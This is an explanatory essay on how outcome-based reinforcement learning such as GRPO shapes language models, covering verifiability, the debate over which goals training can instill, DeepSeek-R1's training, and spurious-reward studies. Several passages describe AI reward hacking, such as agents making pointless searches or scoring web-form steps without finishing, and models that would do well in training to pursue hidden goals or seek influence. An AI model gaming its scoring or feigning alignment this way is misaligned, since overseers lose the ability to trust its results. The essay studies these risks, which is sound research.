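# Verifiability and the goals that outcome-based training can instill in AI

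## How training on scores works, and two rival claims about goals

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring the results of its attempts at a task and adjusting the model toward the attempts that scored higher. Developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to write by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. The method requires a way to tell a better result from a worse one, but no worked example of a good answer. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a few lines of code can score the result.

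That requirement has led people to opposite conclusions about the goals an AI system could acquire. The narrowing claim is that outcome training can instill only goals close to what somebody can measure, such as finishing the task or passing the tests. The widening claim is that it can instill strange goals as easily as familiar ones, or more easily, because the arithmetic is the same whether the score counts cured patients or paperclips. Both claims start from a correct observation about the training, but both are incomplete as stated.

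### One update, worked through

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the scored result. It may be a single written answer or a long stretch of work in which the model opens files and runs programs. A checker then gives the episode a numerical score. The checker can be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, a set of software tests, a second language model, or a person. When a fixed rule computes the score, researchers call it a verifiable reward.

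The number changes nothing until an update rule converts it into an adjustment of the model. A common rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. The model answers the same prompt several times. For each answer, the rule takes the score $R_i$, subtracts the group's mean score $\mu$, and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

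$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Every token (a word or a piece of one) in the answer gets the same advantage. Training then makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and the checker marks one answer right. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. A wrong answer gets −0.58 whether it failed through a slip in the last line or because it was gibberish.

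| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| all 0 or all 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, all four answers get the same score. Each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

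Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the whole update for right-or-wrong scores into one line. Write $s$ for the change to the model's parameters that would make a given answer more likely. Average it over the right answers to get $\bar{s}_+$ and over the wrong answers to get $\bar{s}_-$. The update is then exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

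where $k$ of the $G$ answers are right. The bracket gives the direction, away from the wrong answers and toward the right ones. The standard deviation gives the size. An even split teaches the most and a unanimous group teaches nothing.

Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups would be unanimous at the usual size of eight answers on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. For a problem that a model solves one time in twenty, their formula gives about 66% with eight answers and about 4% with 64, the number that *DeepSeekMath* used. So a model can learn very little even from a perfect checker if it almost never succeeds and all its failures get the same score.

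So the exact filter is that a difference between answers gives the update no direction if it doesn't change the score. Suppose that in the group that scored 1, 1, 0, 0, one right answer came from a careful derivation and the other from a lucky guess. Both have an advantage of 1, so the scores don't favor the derivation over the guess.

Training can also reinforce features that the score doesn't measure, if they correlate with it. Every token of a winning answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with winning. If the one right answer in the first row happens to open with a joke, the joke's tokens also get an advantage of 1.73. Over many groups, this effect averages out if jokes are equally common in right and wrong answers. If they are more common in right ones, training will make the model joke more, even though nobody intended that.

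Much of the rest depends on the model's earlier dispositions, which researchers call its prior. If nine out of ten right answers come from derivations and one from a guess, then nine tenths of the average $\bar{s}_+$ comes from derivations, and training mostly pushes the model toward derivation. This happens because the model already tended to derive its answers, not because the scoring favored derivation over guessing.

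Many training runs also deliberately keep the model near its starting point, using a penalty (the KL term) that grows as the model's answers drift from those of a reference copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that without this penalty a model may drift far from its earlier behavior and exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Bay and Yearick leave the penalty and a cap on the size of each step out of their formula, so the zero in the last row of the table covers only the score's contribution. The penalty can still affect training on a silent group, but it pulls the model toward the reference copy and carries no information from the checker.

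Liu and colleagues also describe a similar filter in an older kind of training, where people compare pairs of answers and a statistical model infers scores from their choices. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score fits the data equally well. Group-relative training also ignores such shifts, so scores of 11, 10, 10, 10 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. Scores of 100, 0, 0, 0 produce the same advantages too, because the method divides by the standard deviation. Under this rule, a designer with a single pass-or-fail score cannot make a model favor passing more strongly by awarding more points for it.

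### Reward, behavior and goal

A reward is a number that a checker produces after a training episode. No checker runs in ordinary use after release. Behavior is what the model does in particular circumstances, and people can observe it. A goal is what a system keeps steering toward when the circumstances change. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a philosophical paper on the motives of possible AIs, Armstrong uses a similar rough test, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals.

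Suppose a model is trained on programming tasks and gets a score of 1 whenever its code passes the tests. The reward is the 1, and the behavior is writing code that passes. The model's goal might be to write software that works, to pass tests, or to get a high mark from whatever checker it believes is running, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the tests are good, these goals lead to the same code and the same score, so the update is the same whichever goal the model has. The goals lead to different code when something changes, for instance when a test contains an error and correct code would fail it.

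So an argument that training will or will not give a model a certain goal has to answer three questions.

1. Can a score express the goal? There must be some number that goes up when the goal is better served.
2. Can an affordable checker compute that score, on real episodes and many thousands of times?
3. Does training on the score produce the goal, or only behavior that matches it in the cases the training covered?

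Even for a very simple goal, a score can be easy to define but hard to compute. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines AIs with odd final goals, such as computing the digits of pi forever or counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A score for the pi goal is easy to write, and a program can compute it with very little computation. A score for the Boracay goal is also easy to write, as the difference between the reported count and the true one, but nobody knows the true count, and a checker would have to count the grains to find it. A trainer would instead use a proxy, a measurable stand-in, such as whether two independent estimates agree.

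The third question remains open in both cases. A model trained only to compute digits of pi will presumably be good at it, but we can't tell from a rising training score whether it would keep computing digits when a user asked for a recipe, or resist someone who wanted to stop it.

### Which results are easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei has given the best-known answer to the second question. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* he starts from the fact that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. Other tasks run the other way: anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and it would take years to find out whether it does people any good. Wei's "law" holds that how easily people can train AI on a task depends on how verifiable the task is, and he gives five conditions:

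- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- speed: checking a solution takes seconds;
- scale: many solutions can go through the checker at once;
- low noise: the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The worked example shows why each of these helps. Speed and scale determine how many groups a developer can score. Noise corrupts the advantages. If the checker passes a wrong answer and fails the right one, the wrong answer gets the advantage of 1.73. A continuous score makes a group useful even when all four attempts fail, because attempts that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 can still be compared with each other. When people disagree about what a good solution is, changing the checker can turn a positive advantage into a negative one.

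People can also make a task more verifiable by doing work in advance. Wei's essay gives the examples of competition mathematics, where an answer key makes checking trivial, and programming, where a thorough set of tests lets people check code without reading it. This matters for the narrowing claim because a goal that training can't instill this year may become trainable once somebody builds a better checker.

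Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gave a shorter list in November 2025. He wrote that a system can practise a task only if the environment is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Group-relative training needs resets because it compares several attempts at the same question. That is easy to arrange for a math problem, but nobody can rerun a real election from the same starting point.

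Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and nearly all of these were easy to verify. This support is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify was unlikely to become popular. The law may well be true, and the mechanism behind it is sound, but benchmark results provide little evidence about tasks that never became benchmarks.

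Wei and Karpathy were both explaining which skills improve fastest. Wei expects a "jagged edge" of ability, with AI much stronger on checkable tasks, and Karpathy was asking which kinds of work AI will take over first. A claim about goals must also assume that a model will steer toward what it has become good at when circumstances change, but a person can become an excellent tax accountant without wanting to minimize taxes anywhere in life. Neither list includes a condition that would justify this assumption.

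### The narrowing claim and its critics

The narrowing claim owes most to Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, an essay on how a world with powerful AI might go wrong gradually. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, contrasts two things one might do for a voter named Bob. To get Bob to vote for Alice, one can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works. To help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, trial and error is no use, because no result comes back that shows whether the help was good. Christiano lists more such pairs:

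| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| persuading someone | helping them work out what is true |
| reducing reported crimes | preventing crime |
| raising reported life satisfaction | helping someone live a good life |
| increasing wealth on paper | increasing real control over resources |

People already find the measurable goals in the left column easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies for the ones that move the measure. At first, the measures and the things they stand for improve together, but later they diverge. A police force that tries to reduce complaints ends up suppressing them, and companies that deliver value "as measured by profit" end up manipulating their customers.

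A commenter on the essay, Donald Hobson, supplied an example that fits the filter exactly. A system with the task of reducing crime makes the crime report forms longer, and reported crime falls. Put that strategy in the same group as one that prevents burglaries, let both cut the number of reports by a tenth, and they get identical advantages. (Hobson thought people would soon notice the forms, and that a system would need many rounds of correction before it found a trick they missed.)

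The argument is that outcome training can instill the goals in the left column but not those in the right column, unless somebody finds a better method. This is a pessimistic claim, because the goals out of reach are mostly the ones people care about. The goals within reach are cruder versions of recognizably human ones. For example, a machine that maximizes reported satisfaction would serve people badly, but they could understand what it was pursuing.

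The user grue_slinky on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, published three objections in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. The first is that, historically, people have tried new optimization tools on everything and stopped using them where they didn't help. After George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s, which made a wide class of optimization problems solvable, he used it to optimize his own diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, got a recommendation of 200 bouillon cubes a day, tried a few more times and went back to eating sensibly. The second objection is that by the end of the 2010s machine learning was already widely used and the predicted trouble had not appeared. In the third, grue_slinky asks why measurability deserves special attention, since deep learning also did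 badly without huge datasets and was weak on cause and effect, and one could tell a similar story of decline about either of those.

Commenters answered each of these objections, with uneven success. Dantzig could ignore his program's advice, whereas a system that learns by acting can do damage before anybody has looked at its plan. That seems right, and it takes away most of the vinegar example's force. On the missing evidence, some pointed to unfair classifiers and to social media feeds that maximize clicks, but people disputed how much harm the feeds did and through which mechanism. One reply to the third objection, more a forecast than an argument, was that deep learning would probably overcome its other weaknesses in time, while doing what people mean rather than what they measure looked like the hardest part.

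Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, set out the argument again step by step and pointed out that much of it depends on the assumption that nobody has found a satisfactory way to make AI systems try to do what their users intend. Clarke also thought that the original essay said too little about why people could not simply reverse course, and proposed reasons such as competition, lobbying, and growing dependence on the systems. Those reasons concern institutions, so the assumption about intent matters more for the question of what training can instill. If some method does teach models to follow the spirit of an instruction, a model could pursue the items in the right column of the table without being scored on any of them.

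A later objection holds that a system would need a broad understanding of the world to manipulate a country's crime statistics for years while people objected. Such a system, the objection goes, could surely learn to follow a loosely worded request, as people do, and would have no special attraction to numbers. Christiano replied that two dispositions fit the training equally naturally: doing what the instruction asks, and doing what the person who gave it would rate highly. He suspected that the second would score better. This seems to be the central disagreement. General ability makes it possible for a model to understand a goal that nobody can measure, but it does not show that scores will select a model that pursues that goal.

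Christiano did not claim that training yields only measurable goals. The second half of his essay describes AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. If training happened upon such a system, it would score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. This worried him because many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is narrow. He was somewhat reassured that training makes small changes to models that already work, so it may arrive at roughly the right behavior before a model is sophisticated enough to behave well for the sake of other goals. He said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. In a comment years later, he gave a simpler version of the argument. A capable model that wants paperclips in the very long run could reason that it should do well in training in order to get them, and training could then select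 that model even though no checker had ever scored paperclips.

### The widening claim, and two kinds of orthogonality

The widening claim starts from the update rule, which uses the scores but not what they measure. A group of episodes with scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 produces the same advantages whether the 1 stands for a correct proof or a room painted green. Anyone who can measure a result can therefore train on it, even if no one would want it for its own sake. Many things people do want, such as help in finding out what is true, are hard to check, so strange objectives may even be easier to train. Bostrom remarked long before the current methods that an AI with simple goals would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Armstrong states the core idea in passing: "Any measurable goal can be paired up with a reward signal".

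The word "measurable" in that sentence is also the condition that the narrowing claim sets, so neither side expects outcome training to score a goal that nobody can measure. They disagree about how far the set of measurable goals extends beyond ordinary tasks and their proxies, and about whether a model trained on a score for an alien goal would adopt that goal or only learn another skill.

Arguments for the widening claim often rely on the orthogonality thesis, which supports them less than people tend to assume. As Bostrom states it, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. This is a claim about possible agents, and he notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be practically easy. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise claims only that at least one suitable agent exists in the space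 of possible designs, and it does not extend the claim to every architecture or every way of building agents. It gives the theoretical design AIXI-tl as an example of a limited architecture, because AIXI-tl's goals can only concern functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rework it to have a goal like making large diamonds in the world.

Armstrong distinguishes agents that can exist in theory from agents that people could build. For the theoretical case, he sets aside a few awkward goals, such as wanting to be less intelligent, and then lists what a critic of the thesis would have to believe about some goal G. These beliefs include that a society with a million years and vast resources could not design an efficient system with goal G, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one. These are strong claims, but rejecting them only commits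 us to saying that some training scheme exists, perhaps with a checker that no one could pay for.

For agents that people could build, he says that his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it, and he falls back on a weaker version, that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. He argues, among other things, that designers could combine algorithms to make an AI with any "easily measurable" goal, which repeats the narrowing claim's condition. He also expects that the first real AIs will come from a particular team using particular methods, and that the team will probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. The team may miss the target, or it may hit it exactly and find out afterwards that it had wanted something else.

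Practical orthogonality is the stronger claim that people could build a highly capable AI with almost any goal. The filter in the update rule is relevant only to this claim. If no practical checker could ever score a certain goal, training on scores would fail as a way to build an agent with that goal, but such an agent would still be possible, so Bostrom's thesis would be unaffected. Likewise, the mere possibility of a paperclip maximizer gives no reason to think that group-relative updates, starting from a model trained on human writing, would produce one.

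Even practical orthogonality does not depend entirely on outcome training, because machines could be given goals in other ways. Designers might write a goal directly into a planning program. Bostrom also considers a digital copy of a person's brain, which might inherit that person's motives, including some that no checker could score.

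## DeepSeek-R1: training on answers that a program can check

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* that September, also describes an experimental model, R1-Zero. Developers usually train a model on worked examples of good answers before they start reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text, so R1-Zero is a nearly pure case of outcome training.

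### What the program scored

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a math problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. On a programming problem, a compiler ran the model's code against a set of tests. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither part scored the reasoning itself.

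DeepSeek's reasoning data included 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming-contest questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the math problems were limited to those whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation.

At each step, R1-Zero attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek applied only a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model and replaced that copy with the current model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could change a lot over the course of training.

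DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts how good an answer is, because it had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. It also said that retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* similarly describes readers' preferences as subjective and therefore an imperfect target for reward, whereas people can verify an answer in math or code.

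On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one. Both final scores are well above the human competitors' average. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes an outside researcher who thought the evidence was "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can give very high performance.

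The model's answers also grew much longer. It began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. DeepSeek had not rewarded the model for writing more or reconsidering its work. Presumably these habits helped it reach right answers, so they were more common in the attempts with positive advantages.

### Language mixing

R1-Zero also tended to switch between English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. Readers found the result hard to follow, but the answer check gave a correct solution the same score whether it used one language or two.

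For R1, the model it meant for users, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. The invented numbers below illustrate its effect on a group of four attempts, all of which have the right format.

| Attempt | Answer score | Share in target language | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
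| right, one language | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| right, mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.67 |
| wrong, one language | 0 | 1.0 | −1 | −0.67 |
| wrong, mixed | 0 | 0.7 | −1 | −1.25 |

If only the answer is scored, the two correct attempts get the same advantage, so the update reinforces them equally. With both rewards, the model still learns mainly to answer correctly, but it also learns to stay in one language.

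The effect is larger when all four attempts are right, because the answer score alone then provides no training signal. If two of those attempts mix languages as above, adding the language reward gives those two an advantage of −1 and the other two an advantage of 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On problems that the model has mastered, a modest difference in wording therefore affects training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong did before.

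In DeepSeek's comparison runs, the language reward slightly reduced the model's performance. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer readable reasoning. Performance may have dropped because some of the training went into wording instead of accuracy, or because switching languages sometimes helped the model find an answer.

The share of target-language words is also only a proxy for readability. After the training stage that introduced this reward, DeepSeek still found the output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". When it selected examples for the next stage, it removed reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The finished R1 may still reason in English when asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

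This case fits the narrowing claim fairly well. A quality that nobody measured went wrong. It improved when somebody found a way to count it, and the part that was easy to count improved most reliably.

### What R1's later stages had to add

R1-Zero was poor at much of what people want from an assistant, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples. These began as R1-Zero's own correct solutions, which human annotators and a language model rewrote in a conversational style.
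2. It ran reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards and the language reward.
3. It fine-tuned on about 800,000 further examples. Some 600,000 concerned reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, with rules for reasoning tasks and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The paper gives results after each stage. IF-Eval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, while AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard estimate which answers users would prefer.

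| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| after stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| after stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| after stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| finished R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training on a few thousand rewritten examples raised instruction-following by 25 points but left the model 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then recovered most of the lost math performance and barely changed the other scores, though ArenaHard fell by about four points. User-preference scores rose sharply after the first stage, which used the rewritten examples, and again in the last stage, when DeepSeek added the learned reward models it had avoided for reasoning.

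To build the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had an earlier language model compare pairs of answers and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers to make the reward model less likely to favor long answers. The comparison prompt followed ArenaHard's format, so part of the gain on that benchmark may come from training toward the same style of judgment.

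DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. According to the paper, scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build.

Some of R1's apparent personality came from the rewritten examples too. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 uses "I" more often because DeepSeek thought users would find that more engaging. DeepSeek warns that these vivid patterns of reasoning mostly reflect its engineering, so R1's use of "I" is weak evidence about how reward changes a model.

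Programming shows another limit. Software engineering tasks have tests, but the tests take a long time to run, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on these tasks, and R1 improved little on them over the company's earlier model. Speed is one of Wei's conditions for an easily verified task, and the lack of it seems to have limited R1's gains here.

### Training on random scores and wrong answers

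*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about crediting the reward with the whole rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using GRPO with five different rewards and keeping everything else the same. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

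| What earned a score of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip | 21.4 |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that answer. They suggest this helped because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound, and because the model had to produce a readable final answer to get any reward.

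It is harder to explain why the coin flip worked. On average, it gives every answer an advantage of zero. Most of the rewarded answers may have been right, but then most of the penalized answers were right as well, so the two effects cancel.

Shao and colleagues point instead to clipping, which caps how much one batch can change a token's probability. A typical cap lets a probability rise by at most a fifth of its old value, so a token at 0.8 can gain up to 0.16, but one at 0.05 can gain only 0.01. The cap therefore leaves more room to strengthen what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, in three ways, the steady improvement disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

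Clipping is one of the two things that Bay and Yearick left out of their formula. In the formula, random scores don't push the model in any consistent direction. If Shao and colleagues are right, a real training run can still push it in a consistent direction, which comes from the model's prior rather than the checker.

Before training on random scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted what it would print, although it couldn't run code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. After the training, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Problems on which it switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the accuracy gain, averaged across the rewards.

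The researchers then forced the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The format reward, given for boxed answers, stopped helping when they withheld it from answers that contained Python. The correct-answer reward still helped under the same restriction, so it must have been doing more than encouraging code.

Random and wrong-answer rewards almost never improved Llama or OLMo, two model families from American developers. OLMo gained substantially only from rewards for correct answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code, but did worse when it did. Nearly all of its gain came from switching back to words, so the same rewards that led another model to write more Python led this one to write less.

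### Did the model remember the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that memorization could explain the Qwen results. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark from May 2025, after Qwen's release, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Many of the MATH-500 problems were therefore probably in Qwen's training text.

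Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards, which were given for any wrong answer, quickly damaged the model's ability. They concluded that spurious rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

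They make a good case that MATH-500 is a bad test for Qwen, but their arithmetic problems leave another possibility open. Solving a competition problem often depends on choosing a good method, and a spurious reward might help a model choose methods it already knows. A long random calculation offers much less choice. Shao and colleagues got an intermediate result on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than all the models in the study. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

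Part of the gain may also be an artifact of the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format made Qwen's base models much worse, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it up to the level it reached without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the random-reward experiments, reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default, compared with a gain of 21.4 points from 300 steps of training with coin-flip rewards.

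Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reported that random rewards also improved some Llama and QwQ models, so contamination in Qwen could not fully explain the gains. Their results may differ from earlier failures with Llama because they included distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's output. They also disputed the clipping explanation. By their analysis, clipping makes a model more predictable but provides no useful learning signal, and greater predictability alone doesn't guarantee better answers. They mention Oertell and colleagues, whose random-reward runs gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made models worse.

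*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account. It argues that particular layers inside the model switch it from reasoning to recall during this kind of training. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. That criterion can't distinguish memorization from real learning, which would produce the same pattern.

Shao and colleagues revised their abstract in February 2026. They had originally left the exact mechanism to future work, but they now give clipping as the explanation and say that the random-reward gains on Qwen do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. The two sides of the original dispute now largely agree on that narrower point about capability.

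### Does the reward add abilities or select them?

Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable answers teaches a model anything new or mostly gets it to use abilities it already had. The random-reward results made the second view popular, at least for the modest amounts of computing that open-source projects can afford. *DeepSeek-R1* also offers some support for it. Its base model had already read a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Verma (2026) titled a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand" in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on runs with one or a few processors.

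The same experiments that called the field's results into question also provide the best evidence that rewarding correct answers can teach a model something new. On the fresh arithmetic problems, correct rewards raised Qwen's performance above what Wu and colleagues regarded as the base model's limit. In the runs by Shao and colleagues, a model trained on correct answers wrote more code at first, then less as its reasoning in plain words became more accurate, which looks more like learning than like strengthening an old habit.

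The two views may be less opposed than they sound. GRPO can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one, so a short run is limited to what the model can already do. But every update changes what the model will try next. After ten thousand updates, it may regularly produce solutions that the original model would almost never have found, even though each update only selected among the model's own attempts.

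We think that correct rewards probably add something real and that early studies of Qwen probably exaggerated how much any reward could do. How far this applies to R1-Zero is less clear, since the experiments with false rewards used much smaller models.

### Why a rule can still be a proxy

A common argument for verifiable rewards is that they don't require a reward model. As Wu and colleagues note, a rule computes the score, so nobody needs to train a separate network, and the signal is precise. This removes one source of trouble, since a learned reward model has errors that training can exploit. But the rule may still measure something other than what its designers wanted.

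DeepSeek's own checks have such gaps. Its science questions offered four to eight options, so a blind guess earned full marks between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Its math check passes a bad derivation that ends in the right number. For some programming problems the original tests were not public, so DeepSeek had a model write new ones. DeepSeek then discarded any test that a correct submission failed, and kept those that caught faulty submissions. This method is sensible, but it selects tests that catch the mistakes earlier programmers made, and a model may make different ones.

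Verma compares checkers across several kinds of task and rates the gap between each check and the real goal. The ratings are one practitioner's judgment, not measurements.

| Task | What the program checks | Gap | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| school math | match with a known answer | low | the program misreads the answer or the model runs out of space |
| locating an object in a picture | overlap with the correct region | low | the training data and the test differ |
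| writing code | tests | low to medium | weak tests |
| answering questions by web search | word overlap with a reference answer | medium | credit for imprecise answers |
| searching efficiently and using sources | counts of searches, repetition and cited support | high | reward hacking |
| completing a web form | final state of the page, plus points for steps | high | collecting points for steps without finishing |

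Each of these checks is a deterministic program. The checks at the top of the table differ from those at the bottom in how many outcomes other than the desired one could earn the same score. If the task is to mark a dog in a picture, a region that overlaps perfectly with the correct one is the desired result. When the task is to place an order online, however, a model can earn the score for filling in a form field without ever submitting the order.

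Verma had this problem with a search agent. He first rewarded the overlap between its answers and the reference answers, which gave more informative scores than pass or fail. The agent began making pointless searches, and training collapsed, because the reward didn't account for the resources each search used or whether the answer was based on the search results.

A model early in training almost never completes the web form, so the obvious fix, rewarding intermediate steps only when the whole task succeeds, would give it no useful signal. Verma's compromise is to reward valid commands and penalize unsafe actions from the start, reward progress only when a program confirms that the page has changed, and reward efficiency only once the model sometimes finishes. This works around the gap but adds rules, and each new rule can have a gap of its own.

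He also recommends keeping full records of what the model did. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring raises the model's score, so the training curve alone looks like success.

### Skills, habits and goals

R1-Zero clearly became skilled at problems with short, checkable answers. We can't tell from this whether it also acquired a goal, or which one, because aiming to solve the problem and aiming to match the answer key would have earned the same rewards. AIME scores can't distinguish these aims either, because AIME graders also compare the final answer with an answer key.

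The wrong-answer experiment is a problem for a simple form of the widening claim. The researchers rewarded Qwen for particular errors, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose. The update rule treated that objective like any other, but what the model learned depended heavily on its prior and on how close the errors were to the truth. Inverted rewards on fresh arithmetic made the model worse, so a perverse score can overcome a model's existing abilities. But that loss of accuracy is far from enough to show that the model tries to be wrong when nobody is scoring it.

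The narrowing claim is more accurate about skills. Across R1's training stages, accuracy improved with the answer checks, while style and helpfulness mostly needed examples or learned judges. But reward also strengthened habits that nobody had scored, such as writing imaginary Python, so training changes more than the checker measures.

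## What a score cannot express: formal results

Several groups of researchers have proved theorems about which goals a score could express in principle. These theorems hold wherever their assumptions do, but the assumptions may not fit the training of a language model. The theorems also concern the behavior that would earn the most reward. They don't establish that training finds this behavior, or that a model trained on a score would adopt the scored objective as its goal.

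### Rewards that look at one step at a time

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a world as a set of states. In each state the agent takes an action, gets a reward and moves to another state. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state. A Markov reward depends only on the current step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. They considered three forms the task could take:

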